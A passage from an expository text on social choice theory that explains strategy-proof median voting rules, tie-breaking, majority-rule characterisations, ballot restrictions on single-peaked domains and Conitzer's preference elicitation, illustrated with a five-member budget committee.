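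Before the vote, the organiser adds n − 1 fixed ballots to the n ballots that the voters will cast. The committee then adopts the median of all 2n − 1:

result = median(p₁, …, pₙ, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the reported peaks, and b₁ to bₙ₋₁ are options the organiser chose in advance. Together there are 2n − 1 of them, an odd number, so the median is always a single option. Moulin proved that these are exactly the rules that are strategy-proof, treat all voters alike and are efficient, meaning that they never choose an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

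Such a rule is strategy-proof. The fixed ballots have the same effect as n − 1 extra voters whose reports never change (Border and Jordan called them "phantom" voters), so the earlier argument about the median peak still applies. The five budget voters need four fixed ballots, and the organiser sets the rule by choosing them.

| Fixed ballots | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 50, 50 | 30 | The median of the voters' peaks wins |
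| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | The smallest peak wins |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | The largest peak wins |
| 10, 10, 10, 50 | 20 | The second-smallest peak wins, so any increase needs the support of four voters |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | The budget stays at 20 unless all the voters want more or all want less |

In the first row, the nine ballots in order are 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, and the fifth is 30. The two low fixed ballots cancel out the two high ones. In the second row, the five lowest ballots are all 10, so V1 alone determines the result, although the other four voters all prefer 20 to 10. A strategy-proof rule can therefore overrule a majority. The last two rows could suit a committee that wants to make change difficult, perhaps with last year's budget as the fixed ballot.

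An efficient rule that treats voters alike needs n − 1 fixed ballots. Suppose j voters report the lowest option and the other n − j report the highest. Because the rule treats voters alike, the result depends only on j, which can be any whole number from 0 to n. Weymark shows that the n + 1 possible results are the fixed ballots. An efficient rule must choose the highest option when everyone reports it, and likewise the lowest, so two of the fixed ballots are at opposite ends of the axis. These two cancel out, leaving n − 1.

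Conversely, with only n − 1 fixed ballots the rule is always efficient. The median is the nth lowest of the 2n − 1 ballots. Since only n − 1 ballots are fixed, the n lowest must include at least one voter's, so at least one voter's peak is at or below the result. By the same reasoning, at least one is at or above it. Any move away from the result would therefore make somebody worse off.

An organiser who does not require efficiency can use all n + 1 fixed ballots to limit the outcome. With three fixed ballots at 10 and three at 40, the five-member committee adopts its median peak if that lies between 10 and 40, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. If all five voters report 50, the outcome is 40.

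The harder half of the theorem is proving that no other rules qualify. Weymark starts with a single voter. Once everyone else has voted, the results this voter can bring about form an unbroken stretch of the axis, and a strategy-proof rule must choose the point in that stretch nearest the voter's peak. For example, if the others report 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the committee uses the plain median, V5 can obtain only results from 20 to 30. V5's peak is 50, so the result is 30. The nearest point is also the median of the voter's peak and the two ends of the stretch. Weymark then derives the full formula by adding one voter at a time.

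Collecting full rankings would not give the organiser any more efficient, strategy-proof rules to choose from. Moulin assumed that ballots name only a peak, but Weymark shows that every such rule on the single-peaked domain uses only the peaks. A strategy-proof rule can use the rest of the ranking only if there is a gap on the axis between its possible outcomes. One example is a majority vote between only 10 and 50. Voters with a peak of 30 may disagree about which of the two is better, so the committee needs to know more than their peaks. This rule is strategy-proof but inefficient, because it chooses 10 or 50 even if all five voters have a peak of 30.

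Some committees want to give certain members more weight. If V5's ballot counts three times, the seven ballots are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, and the median is 40. Moulin's most general theorem covers such cases. For each group S of voters, including the empty group, the organiser sets a cap a(S), which must not rise when the group gains members. The rule finds the larger of a(S) and the highest peak reported in S for each group, then selects the smallest of these values. The members of S can therefore hold the result down to a(S) by all reporting a(S) or less. Five voters form 32 groups, so the organiser must set 32 caps. The plain median is the case in which any three voters can hold the budget down to 10 and no smaller group can limit it.

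The companies in the Iranian Oil Consortium used a weighted rule of this kind from 1954 to set Iran's yearly output. Each company voted for an output level, and its vote had a fixed weight. The consortium adopted the highest level that companies with at least 70% of the total weight had matched or exceeded in their votes. Any group with more than 30% of the weight could therefore cap production.

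Under all these rules, it is also impossible for a group of voters to coordinate a lie that benefits every member. If a lie moves the result to the right and all the liars gain, their peaks must be to the right of the original result. But their truthful ballots were already on that side, and changing those ballots cannot move the result further right.

### Tie rules for an even number of voters

With an even number of voters, the plain median leaves a choice between two middle peaks. Suppose four voters have peaks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the committee can adopt any amount. Every amount from 20 to 30 is then a weak Condorcet winner. The voter at 30 is the most likely to be tempted to misreport, because reporting 40 could pull the result upwards.

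| Tie rule | Truthful result | Result if the voter at 30 reports 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed extra ballot at 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fixed extra ballot at 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Casting vote for the voter at 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Even lottery between the middle peaks | 20 or 30 | 20 or 40 |
| Midpoint of the middle peaks | 25 | 30 |

The lie helps only under the midpoint rule. The middle peaks become 20 and 40, so the result is 30, the voter's true peak. The voter at 20 can likewise report 10, which moves the midpoint from 25 to 20. If both lie, the middle peaks are 10 and 40 and the result is 25 again.

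When voters are truthful, a fixed ballot at 25 gives the same result as the midpoint, but it does not tempt them to misreport, because it stays at 25 whatever they report. This is a special case of Moulin's formula. Four voters need three fixed ballots, and the organiser has put one at each end of the axis and the third at 25. When only the winner matters, the reserve ranking described earlier for breaking ties works the same way, with its peak as the third fixed ballot.

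Black's solution for committees with an even number of members was to give one member a casting vote to break ties. This produces the same winner as counting that member's ballot twice. Because it does not treat the voters alike, it falls under the weighted version of the theorem. If the chair has the casting vote and is the voter at 10, the five ballots are 10, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the median, 20, wins. Reporting anything above 20 would only move the result further from the chair's peak, and nothing the chair reports can bring it below 20.

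The lottery needs a different argument because voters now compare chances instead of single results. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, use a strict standard. For every option x, telling the truth must give the voter at least as high a chance of an outcome as good as x or better as lying would. A truthful ballot then maximises the voter's expected satisfaction, however strongly they feel about particular options. Any mixture of strategy-proof rules with fixed odds meets this standard, because the voter does best by being truthful whichever rule is drawn. The lottery is a mixture of two such rules, one that always takes the lower middle peak and one that always takes the upper.

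Under the lottery, the voter at 30 does worse by lying, because the lie replaces a chance of 30, the voter's favourite, with an equal chance of 40. The lie raises the average outcome from 25 to 30, as under the midpoint rule, but the committee never adopts the average. The odds must not depend on the ballots, since voters could then lie to improve them.

### What singles out majority rule

If the smallest peak and the median are both strategy-proof, an organiser needs another reason to prefer the median. One reason is that majority rule keeps voters truthful on the larger domain that Campbell and Kelly study, which contains every combination of strict rankings with a Condorcet winner. (Papers on this subject call it "the Condorcet domain", a different use of the term from the one above.) Campbell and Kelly prove that if the number of voters is odd and there are at least three options, any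 strategy-proof rule on this domain that lets every option win for some set of ballots must either be a dictatorship or always elect the Condorcet winner.

Under the smallest-peak rule, a voter on this domain can gain by lying. Suppose two of three voters put 20 first and the third ranks the budgets 30-10-20, which has a valley at 20 and is therefore excluded from the single-peaked domain. If all three vote truthfully, the smallest peak is 20, so the third voter's last choice wins. By reporting 10-20-30, this voter makes 10 win instead. Budget 20 is the Condorcet winner both before and after the lie, so both combinations of ballots belong to the domain.

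The proof has three stages. Campbell and Kelly first show that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. They then show that, unless the rule is a dictatorship, an option wins if more than half the voters rank it first. The last stage extends this to Condorcet winners with fewer first places. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner but the rule elects y. More than half the voters prefer x to y, and fewer than half rank x first, so somebody prefers x to y without ranking x first. If this voter moves x to the top, x is still the Condorcet winner and has one more first place. If the rule elects every Condorcet winner with that many first places, the voter has gained by lying. A strategy-proof rule must therefore elect x in the original case too, and repeating the argument covers Condorcet winners with fewer and fewer first places.

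In *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"*, Campbell and Kelly (2016) repaired an error in the published proof without changing the theorem.

### Why an even number of voters allows other rules

*Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain* (Merrill, 2011) shows that the theorem is false when the number of voters is even. Brandt and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the margins. With an even number of voters, every win is by at least two votes, so one voter changing sides can at most produce a tie. Since no single voter can replace one Condorcet winner with another, a rule can respond to the Condorcet winner in strange ways without giving any voter a reason to lie.

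With four voters, a rule could elect 20 when 10 is the Condorcet winner, 10 when 20 is, and the Condorcet winner otherwise. The result depends only on which budget is the Condorcet winner, and no voter can change that alone while staying in the domain. The rule is absurd, but it is strategy-proof, has no dictator and lets every budget win. The two-voter rule mentioned earlier, which always elects the first voter's second choice, is strategy-proof for the same reason.

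There are several ways to exclude such rules:

- **Guard against pairs of voters.** Campbell and Kelly found that for even n, majority rule is again the only non-dictatorial possibility if neither one voter nor two voters acting together can gain by lying. Two voters can turn a lead of two votes into a deficit of two. Suppose three of the four voters rank 10 first and 20 second, and the fourth has these two the other way round. The strange rule elects 20. If two of the three swap 10 and 20 on their ballots, 20 becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule elects 10, their favourite.
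- **Require equal treatment.** Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Anonymous, neutral, and strategy-proof rules on the Condorcet domain*, require the rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike. With at least three voters and four options, only majority rule is then strategy-proof, whether n is odd or even. They left open the case of three options when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved that the result holds there too.
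- **Fix a tie-breaking ranking.** Brandt and colleagues add one fixed ranking to the ballots and enlarge the domain to include every combination that then has a Condorcet winner. One voter can now change the winner, as in an odd electorate.

Equal treatment excludes the strange rule, which elects 20 when 10 is the Condorcet winner. If we swap 20 and 30 in every ranking, 10 is still the Condorcet winner, so the strange rule still elects 20, but a rule that treats options alike would have to elect 30. The two-voter rule treats options alike but not voters, because only the first voter's second choice can affect the result.

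The tie-breaking method also settles which rules that use chance are strategy-proof. Brandt and colleagues assume at least three voters and three options, and require that each option be certain to win for some set of ballots. For odd n, the strategy-proof rules on the original domain are exactly the mixtures, with fixed odds, of the Condorcet rule and a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favourite. The same holds for even n on the enlarged domain, where the fixed ranking breaks ties, so in both cases allowing chance adds no new way of finding a compromise.

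### Equal treatment on the single-peaked domain

These results concern a domain that includes many rankings with valleys, so they may not matter to an organiser who is confident that everyone shares an axis. A theorem of Dasgupta and Maskin is more useful to such an organiser because it also applies to the single-peaked domain. Majority rule is not the only strategy-proof rule on that domain, so they add further conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, treat voters alike, treat options alike, and keep the same winner if some losing options drop out. It must also produce a single clear winner except in a negligible set of cases. If any rule meets all these requirements on a domain, that rule is majority rule.

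The condition that removing a losing option should not change the choice is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from the condition of that name in Arrow's theorem. It suits a committee whose options may prove impossible after the vote, because ruling out a budget the committee had already rejected should not change its choice.

The proof begins with two options, and a committee of five shows how it works. Suppose three voters prefer x and two prefer y, but the rule elects y. If the rule treats all voters alike and both options alike, it must elect x when two voters prefer x and three prefer y. Then one of those three could pretend to prefer x. The ballots would match the first situation, and the rule would elect y, the voter's preferred option. A strategy-proof rule must therefore follow a 3–2 majority. It must also follow a 4–1 majority, since otherwise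 one of the four who prefer x could pretend to prefer y, which would leave a 3–2 majority for x and get x elected.

With more than two options, the rule cannot elect y when a majority prefers x to y. If it did, y would still have to win after every option except x and y dropped out, but the rule has to follow the majority when there are only two options.

These conditions exclude Moulin's smallest-peak rule because it does not treat options alike. If we swap 10 with 50 and 20 with 40 in every ranking, the five peaks are the same set of numbers as before, so the rule elects 10 again. Equal treatment requires it to elect 50 after the swap.

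Putting all four fixed ballots at the middle budget, 30, avoids that bias towards one end of the axis but conflicts with the condition about losing options. Suppose four voters have a peak of 10 and one has a peak of 40. The median of the nine ballots is 30, so 30 wins. If all the budgets except 10 and 30 drop out, 30 must still win, even though four of the five voters prefer 10. By the argument for two options, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can choose 30 here and remain strategy-proof.

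Dasgupta and Maskin state their theorem for a continuum of voters, where exact ties are negligible and the difference between odd and even electorates does not arise. Merrill points out in *Strategy-Proofness on the Condorcet Domain* that this approximates a large electorate but does not give an exact answer for an arbitrary even number of voters. Dasgupta and Maskin also count lies by groups as violations of strategy-proofness, but they note that with a finite number of voters the proof would need to consider only lies by individuals.

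In an earlier draft, Dasgupta and Maskin showed that with three candidates, dropping the condition about losing options leaves exactly two rules. Carlstein identifies these as majority rule and the Borda count, on domains that are rich enough. The Borda count rewarded a lie in the example at the start of this section, so it can be strategy-proof only on other domains. One is the set abc, bca and cab, which produces the majority cycle and so may leave pairwise voting without a winner. If voters may submit only these three rankings, a truthful ballot already gives the preferred option in every pair the largest permitted lead over the other, so the Borda count is strategy-proof.

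Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-Proofness and the Salience of Single-Peakedness*, ask what preferences must look like for a strategy-proof rule to exist when the number of voters is even. The rule must also use only the voters' peaks, treat voters alike and choose an option whenever it is everybody's favourite. If the set of possible preferences is rich enough in a sense they define, such a rule exists only if preferences satisfy a generalised form of single-peakedness, in which the order of the options need not be a line. This order ranks x above y if the rule elects x when half of the voters report x as their peak and the other half report y.

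This condition can be weaker than ordinary single-peakedness. Suppose two voters choose among the five budgets by taking the median of their peaks and a fixed ballot at 30. One voter ranks the budgets 10, 20, 30, 50, 40 from best to worst. This ranking is not single-peaked, because 40 ranks below both 30 and 50. But a truthful report of 10 keeps the result at 30 or below, so this voter never has to choose between 40 and 50 and has no reason to lie.

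## When ballots need not fit the axis

A voter whose preferences are single-peaked can still submit a ranking that is not. The proofs that voters do best to vote truthfully assume that false rankings fit the axis too. Elkind and colleagues similarly define manipulation to include a lie only if the ballots belong to the domain both with and without it. An ordinary ballot paper with a blank space next to each option allows any ranking, so a voter can create a cycle on purpose.

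### A lie that creates a cycle

Three voters rank the options abc, bca and cba. All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, and b is the Condorcet winner. The third voter prefers c, but no single-peaked ballot from this voter can make c win. When ballots need not fit the axis, the voter can also report cab, which has a valley at b.

| Pairwise election | Third voter reports cba (true) | Third voter reports cab |
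|---|---|---|
| a against b | b wins 2–1 | a wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b wins 2–1 | b wins 2–1 |
| a against c | c wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |

The lie moves a vote from b, the voter's second choice, to a, their last choice. Now a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so the committee needs a fallback rule to choose the winner. If b wins under that rule, the lie has changed nothing. If a wins, the voter is worse off, and if c wins, the voter has gained their first choice by lying. A voter can sometimes gain by lying in the same way when the committee votes on pairs in stages.

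Each option is now ranked first by one voter, second by another and last by the third. As with a tied vote, the committee therefore has to use a fixed order of the options, favour one voter or choose at random. If the fixed order is reverse alphabetical, c wins.

The first voter, who ranks c last, could make b beat both other options again by reporting bac. But this voter would have to anticipate the lie, and lie too, to get the result that honest voting would have produced.

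The budget committee has the same problem. V5's true ranking is 50-40-30-20-10, and 30 wins when everyone is truthful. None of V5's fifteen false single-peaked ballots improves on that. If V5 may submit any of the 120 possible rankings, the result depends on how the ballot orders 20, 30 and 40:

- If V5 ranks 30 above 20 (60 ballots), 30 still wins.
- If V5 ranks 20 above both 30 and 40 (40 ballots), 20 wins.
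- If V5 ranks 40 above 20 and 20 above 30 (20 ballots), then 20 beats 30, 30 beats 40 and 40 beats 20, and there is no Condorcet winner.

Only the last twenty ballots could help V5, and all of them have a valley at 30. Suppose the committee uses Borda points when there is no Condorcet winner, with four points for first place and none for last. If V5 reports 40-50-20-30-10, the winner changes from 30 to 40, because budget 40 gets 13 points while 20 and 30 get 12 each.

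To do this safely, V5 needs to know how the others will vote. If V3's ranking were 30-20-10-40-50 instead of 30-40-20-50-10, the same false ballot would make 20 the Condorcet winner, and V5 prefers 30 to 20.

### Why changing the fallback rule does not help

The folk theorem about the Condorcet rule does not cover these lies because, as Campbell and Kelly stress, its proof requires that the true rankings and the reported rankings each have a Condorcet winner. Every extension of the rule to all possible ballots rewards such a lie in some case.

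This is easy to check for three voters, three options and a rule that does not use chance. Suppose the ballots are abc, bca and cab. Whichever option the rule picks, there is a set of true rankings from which some voter would want to create this cycle by casting a false ballot.

| Rule's choice for the cycle | True rankings | Axis they fit | Condorcet winner | Lie that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
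| a | acb, bca, cab | a, c, b | c | The first voter reports abc and gets a |
| b | abc, bac, cab | b, a, c | a | The second voter reports bca and gets b |
| c | abc, bca, cba | a, b, c | b | The third voter reports cab and gets c |

In each case, the liar moves the true Condorcet winner, their second choice, to the bottom of the ballot. With three options, the argument works for any larger odd number of voters, because we can add pairs of voters with opposite rankings, whose votes cancel in every pairwise election.

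The true rankings in each row are single-peaked on a common axis, but the axis differs from row to row. If the committee knows that the axis is a, b, c, only the last row can arise, and choosing b for this cycle would remove the incentive to vote untruthfully, but a rule that ignores the axis has no basis for choosing b.

Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, study voters whose preferences are single-peaked on some shared axis that nobody has specified. They prove that any non-dictatorial rule that does not explicitly use an order of the options fixed in advance will sometimes let a voter or group gain by misreporting their preferences. They conclude that most real lawmaking systems have this weakness, even when policies lie on a single line and some policy is stable against every majority.

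When no axis is specified, truthful voting can't be a dominant strategy for everyone unless the rule is dictatorial. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests why. Every ranking is single-peaked on some axis, so without a specified axis, a voter might hold any ranking. The theorem shows that when rankings are unrestricted and at least three options can win, only dictatorial rules make truthful voting a dominant strategy for everyone.

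These findings are consistent with the earlier guarantee because they allow different lies. The theorem of Penn and colleagues depends on lies that leave the ballots without a common axis. If the ballots still had to share an axis after a lie, the Condorcet rule would be a counterexample whenever the number of voters is odd.

| Rule | True rankings | Ballots allowed after a lie | Who may lie | Can a lie pay? |
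|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule (Campbell and Kelly) | Any with a Condorcet winner | Any with a Condorcet winner | One voter or a group | No |
| Majority rule (Dasgupta and Maskin) | From a domain without cycles | From the same domain | One voter or a group | No |
| Any extension of the Condorcet rule to all rankings (Campbell and Kelly) | Any with a Condorcet winner | Any | One voter | Yes, in some case |
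| Any non-dictatorial rule that ignores the axis (Penn and colleagues) | Single-peaked on some shared axis | Need not share an axis | One voter or a group | Yes, in some case |

Conitzer's statement that single-peaked voters have no incentive to misreport is correct under the conditions in the first two rows.

The last two rows still allow a rule that uses a known axis and does not always elect the Condorcet winner. One such rule elects the median of the reported peaks. In the three-voter example, the third voter's reported peak is c whether the ballot is cba or cab, so b wins either way. However, the median peak can lose a pairwise election when some ballots have valleys. If the axis is a, b, c and the ballots are abc, bac and cab, the median peak is b, but a beats b 2–1.

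### Drawing the winner at random

Dasgupta and Maskin propose a fallback that needs no axis. They accept that an organiser may know enough to restrict the ballots when citizens vote on the level of a public good. They think this is less likely in presidential elections, and they consider it unrealistic to assume that voters who misreport their preferences will submit only rankings within the domain.

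Their rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is exactly one. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with equal chances, from the Smith set, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. In the three-voter cycle, the Smith set contains all three options. If V5 reports 40-50-20-30-10, the Smith set contains 20, 30 and 40, because each of them beats both 10 and 50.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the true preferences come from a domain without Condorcet cycles, this rule is safe from lies by individuals and groups, even if the liars may submit any rankings they like. They work with a continuum of voters, but the main step is the same for an odd number of voters with strict preferences:

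1. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner when everyone is truthful, and a lie leaves the ballots without a Condorcet winner.
2. Some option y in the Smith set now beats x. If x is itself in the set, it must have lost to another member, or it would still be the Condorcet winner. If x is outside the set, every member beats it.
3. Since x beat y before the lie, at least one liar must have stopped voting for x against y. This liar truly prefers x to y.
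4. The draw might select y, so this liar risks a result that is worse than x.

In the three-voter example, x is b and y is a. The third voter can create a one-in-three chance that c wins, but only by accepting an equal chance that a wins.

The voter's values for the three options determine whether that risk is enough to keep them honest. Suppose c is worth 1 to the third voter, b is worth 0.3 and a is worth 0. Telling the truth gives b for certain, worth 0.3. Lying gives each option with probability 1/3, which is worth (1 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or about 0.43, on average. A voter who maximises expected value will therefore lie. More generally, if b is worth u, lying is worth (1 + u)/3 on average, which is more than u whenever u is less than one half, meaning that the voter thinks b is closer in value to a than to c.

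For V5, the lie replaces a guaranteed budget of 30 with an equal chance of 20, 30 or 40. The average budget stays at 30. V5 gains on average if going from 30 to 40 would help them more than going from 30 to 20 would hurt them.

These examples do not contradict the theorem, because it counts a lie as successful only if it carries no risk of a worse result. Dasgupta and Maskin say in a footnote that they assume any such risk, however small, deters a voter. A voter would therefore turn down a 99% chance of something better to avoid a 1% chance of something slightly worse. The standard is stricter for groups, since a lie fails if even one member faces such a risk. The theorem therefore shows that no voter or group can gain by lying without risking a worse result, which is much weaker than showing that voting truthfully is always the best choice.

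No other lottery solves the problem. Brandt and colleagues use the stricter standard that a lie must never raise a voter's expected value. Gibbard showed that if voters may submit any rankings, only random dictatorships, which elect the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, meet this standard and let every option win for certain in some case. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for an odd number of voters, the same is true of much smaller domains, namely any connected domain that contains every combination of ballots with a Condorcet winner and at least one without. Roughly, a domain is connected if one can get from any combination of ballots in it to any other by swapping neighbouring options on one ballot at a time, without leaving the domain.

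Under a random dictatorship, the third voter gains nothing by lying, but the majority's choice can lose. If the truthful ballots are abc, bca and cba and each voter is equally likely to be picked, each option wins with probability 1/3, even though b beats both a and c by majority vote. The third voter obtained this same lottery by lying under Dasgupta and Maskin's rule.

Even the weaker guarantee requires strict preferences, which Dasgupta and Maskin assume. Suppose the third voter ranks c first and is indifferent between a and b. The other two rankings are still abc and bca, so b ties with a and beats c. If the committee elects b as the only unbeaten option, the third voter can report cab and create the cycle. The draw then gives c a one-in-three chance of winning, and the third voter is no worse off if a wins instead of b.

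*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) proves that this problem is general. If there are more than two options and voters may be indifferent between some of them, then under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, a voter can sometimes benefit from lying. The paper counts a lie as beneficial only if every possible winner after the lie is at least as good for the voter as every possible winner before it, and at least one is better than some possible winner before it. The proof uses a group with three times as many voters as options.

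### Restricting the ballots

An organiser who knows the axis can prevent these lies by limiting what voters may submit. The simplest way is to ask each voter only for their peak, as Moulin did, and adopt the median peak.

The disadvantage is that this produces a winner but no list of fallbacks. If the budget committee learns only the peaks 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and 30 then proves impossible, the next winner is 20 or 40, whichever V3 prefers, so the organiser would have to ask V3 again.

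Full rankings avoid a second vote, but the organiser must then refuse ballots with valleys. A form can rule these out automatically by having the voter mark a peak on the printed axis and then repeatedly add the next option on the left or right until the ranking is complete. This procedure can produce every single-peaked ranking and no others.

If voters write their rankings freely and the organiser discards those with valleys, an even number of ballots may remain. A voter still cannot gain by spoiling their own ballot if the other ballots fit the axis, the full number of voters is odd and a single-peaked reserve ranking breaks any ties. The reserve ranking then acts as the missing ballot, so spoiling a ballot has the same effect as submitting the reserve ranking. Because that ranking fits the axis, voting truthfully is at least as good for the voter as submitting it.

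Both methods require the organiser to announce the axis before the vote. Suppose the committee receives abc, bca and cab and decides afterwards that one of them must be invalid. It cannot tell which one from the ballots alone, because only cab has a valley if b is in the middle of the axis, only abc if c is, and only bca if a is.

The organiser can also accept every ballot. The committee then elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the median of the reported peaks along the axis. This removes the incentive to misreport in both examples. When the third voter reports cab, the reported peaks are a, b and c, so b still wins. When V5 reports 40-50-20-30-10, the peaks are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40, so 30 still wins.

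The earlier proofs show why this works for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. If a lie leads to a different Condorcet winner, the liar does not prefer the new winner, by the folk theorem. If it leads to a cycle, the result is the median of the reported peaks, and the liar cannot move that median to an option they prefer.

This guarantee holds only if the other ballots fit the axis. Suppose the axis is a, b, c and the other two ballots are abc and cab. A voter whose true ranking is bac gets a by voting truthfully, because a is the Condorcet winner. If this voter reports bca instead, the majorities form a cycle and the median peak, b, wins. Under the plain median rule, b would have won with the truthful ballot.

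### The case against forcing ballots to fit

All these methods rely on the announced axis matching how the voters think. If it does not, a restricted ballot makes some people misreport their preferences. Conitzer raises this objection and calls the merits of requiring single-peaked reports "somewhat debatable", but he notes that the requirement prevents cycles in the reported preferences, so there is a natural collective ranking. He compares it to an auction that allows bids on only some bundles of items, which presumably still gives better results than selling each item separately.

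A voter whose true ranking does not fit the axis can lose a lot by having to submit one that does. Suppose the third voter's true ranking is cab, while the others vote abc and bca. On the axis a, b, c, this voter may submit only four rankings. The closest to the truth is cba, which swaps only a and b, but it makes b, the voter's last choice, win. Submitting bac or bca also makes b win. The best available ballot is abc, which makes a win but ranks the voter's true favourite, c, last.

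If the first voter had ranked the options cba, the third voter could have made c win by reporting cba. The third voter's best ballot therefore depends on how the others vote, so this voter has no dominant strategy. When ballots are restricted, voters whose preferences fit the axis don't need to predict how others will vote, but voters whose preferences don't fit it do.

The count may also show majority support that the result does not have. If the third voter reports abc, the collective ranking is abc, and a beats c 2–1. But the second and third voters both prefer c to a, and the true preferences form a cycle that does not appear in the restricted ballots.

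Asking only for peaks does not avoid the problem. With truthful peaks of a, b and c, the median is b, and the cab voter can get a by reporting a peak of a. An organiser can reduce such opportunities by adding fixed ballots that make it harder for one person to change the result. With two fixed ballots at b, for example, the cab voter can't change the result alone, but neither can the first voter, whatever peak they report. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, give exact conditions for comparing median rules by how open they are to manipulation. The conditions depend largely on each voter's power to change the outcome alone.

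Conitzer mentions another approach, choosing the options so that preferences are likely to be single-peaked, but he calls its merits debatable too. With only two options, every ranking is single-peaked, but whoever chooses the two options may also determine the winner. For example, if the true rankings are abc, bca and cab, each option wins one of the three possible pairwise votes.

With restricted ballots, an organiser also cannot tell from the votes that the axis is wrong, because every valid ballot is single-peaked whatever the voter really thinks. To check the axis, the organiser has to let people submit rankings that contradict it, for example in a survey before the vote.

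## Collecting the votes: all at once, by comparisons or in stages

So far, voters have handed in their ballots all at once. An organiser can also question them one at a time, or hold a series of votes that eliminates options. Both methods can find the same winner with less work for the voters. But if a voter's answer can influence what others do later, truthful voting is no longer a dominant strategy. A badly ordered series of votes can even reward lying when everyone else votes honestly.

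### Asking questions instead of collecting rankings

Voters have to work out a long ranking before they can write it down, so Conitzer studies an organiser who only asks which of two options a voter prefers. If preferences are unrestricted, finding a voter's ranking this way amounts to sorting a list. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings, so any method must ask some voters at least 22 questions.

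If the organiser knows the axis, Conitzer's method starts by finding the voter's peak. The organiser asks the voter to compare two neighbouring options in the middle of the axis. If the voter prefers the left one, the peak is that option or one further left, so the search continues on that side, and vice versa. Each answer removes about half the remaining options, so finding the peak among m options takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up.

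The method then builds the ranking outwards from the peak, as on the ballot form described earlier. Each question is a choice between the next option on the left and the next on the right. Once one side runs out, the remaining options follow in order. The peak and the last option need no question at this stage, so this stage takes at most m − 2 questions and the whole method takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉.

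V3, whose ranking is 30-40-20-50-10, answers five questions. The limit for five options is six.

| Question | V3's answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40? | 30 | The peak is 30 or less |
| 20 or 30? | 30 | The peak is 30 |
| 20 or 40? | 40 | 40 is second |
| 20 or 50? | 20 | 20 is third |
| 10 or 50? | 50 | 50 is fourth and 10 is last |

Elkind and colleagues describe a simpler method, which builds the ranking from the bottom up, as in the earlier count of single-peaked rankings. At each step, the voter compares the two remaining ends of the axis. V3 would compare 10 with 50, then 20 with 50, 20 with 40 and 30 with 40. The method always takes m − 1 questions. No method can guarantee fewer, because there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings to tell apart.

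Conitzer's method can still be quicker for voters with extreme peaks. V5 needs only two questions, since a peak of 50 leaves one possible ranking. The budget committee answers 18 questions in total under Conitzer's method and 20 under the other method.

With Conitzer's method, the organiser can also stop after finding each voter's peak if the committee wants only a winner, since the median peak is the Condorcet winner.

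| Options | Any ranking: at least | Conitzer's method: at most | From the bottom | Peak only: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 525 | 105 | 99 | 7 |

Finding the full collective ranking, which provides fallbacks if the winner is unavailable, can take many more questions than finding the winner alone. Conitzer proves that for an odd number of voters n and an even number of options m, it can take at least (n + 1)m/4 questions, even if the organiser moves back and forth between voters. With 101 voters and 100 options, that is 2,550 questions, whereas finding all the peaks, and so the winner, takes at most 707.

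The organiser can ask even fewer questions by assuming that voters rank options by their distance from an ideal point. Each comparison of two options then shows which side of their midpoint the voter's ideal lies on. Conitzer's search over these midpoints finds the full ranking with at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ questions. The five budgets have only seven different midpoints, so three questions are enough. V3 prefers 40 to 20, 30 to 50 and 30 to 40, so V3's ideal lies between 30 and 35 and the ranking is 30-40-20-50-10.

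This assumption is stronger than single-peakedness. Conitzer gives the example of a voter who wants a budget to be as large as possible up to 500, but would rather have nothing than 501. A member of our committee with the ranking 40-30-20-10-50 would be similar. The three questions would place this voter's ideal between 35 and 40, and the organiser would record 50 as the third choice instead of the last.

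### When the organiser does not know the axis

Conitzer gives two reasons for a method that does not need the axis in advance. The organiser may not know it, and voters may think that announcing one is an attempt to influence the result. Without the axis, the first voter's ranking could be anything, so the organiser has to find it with an ordinary sorting method. Once that ranking is known, the organiser can find each later voter's with at most 4m − 6 comparisons.

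Suppose the organiser knows V5's ranking, 50-40-30-20-10, and turns to V3. Without an axis, the organiser doesn't know which options are neighbours and has to find V3's peak by comparing the best option so far with each new one. This takes four questions and shows that the peak is 30.

The next step is to find the options between the two voters' peaks, which are the ones each voter prefers to the other's peak. V5 prefers 40 to 30, and one question shows that V3 prefers 40 to 50, so 40 lies between 30 and 50. The two voters must rank these three options in opposite orders, so V3's ranking is 30-40-50.

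The organiser then inserts the remaining options in V5's order of preference. V3 prefers 40 to 20 and 20 to 50, so 20 goes between them, and 10 goes below 50. With Conitzer's procedure, the organiser asks nine questions in all, one of them twice.

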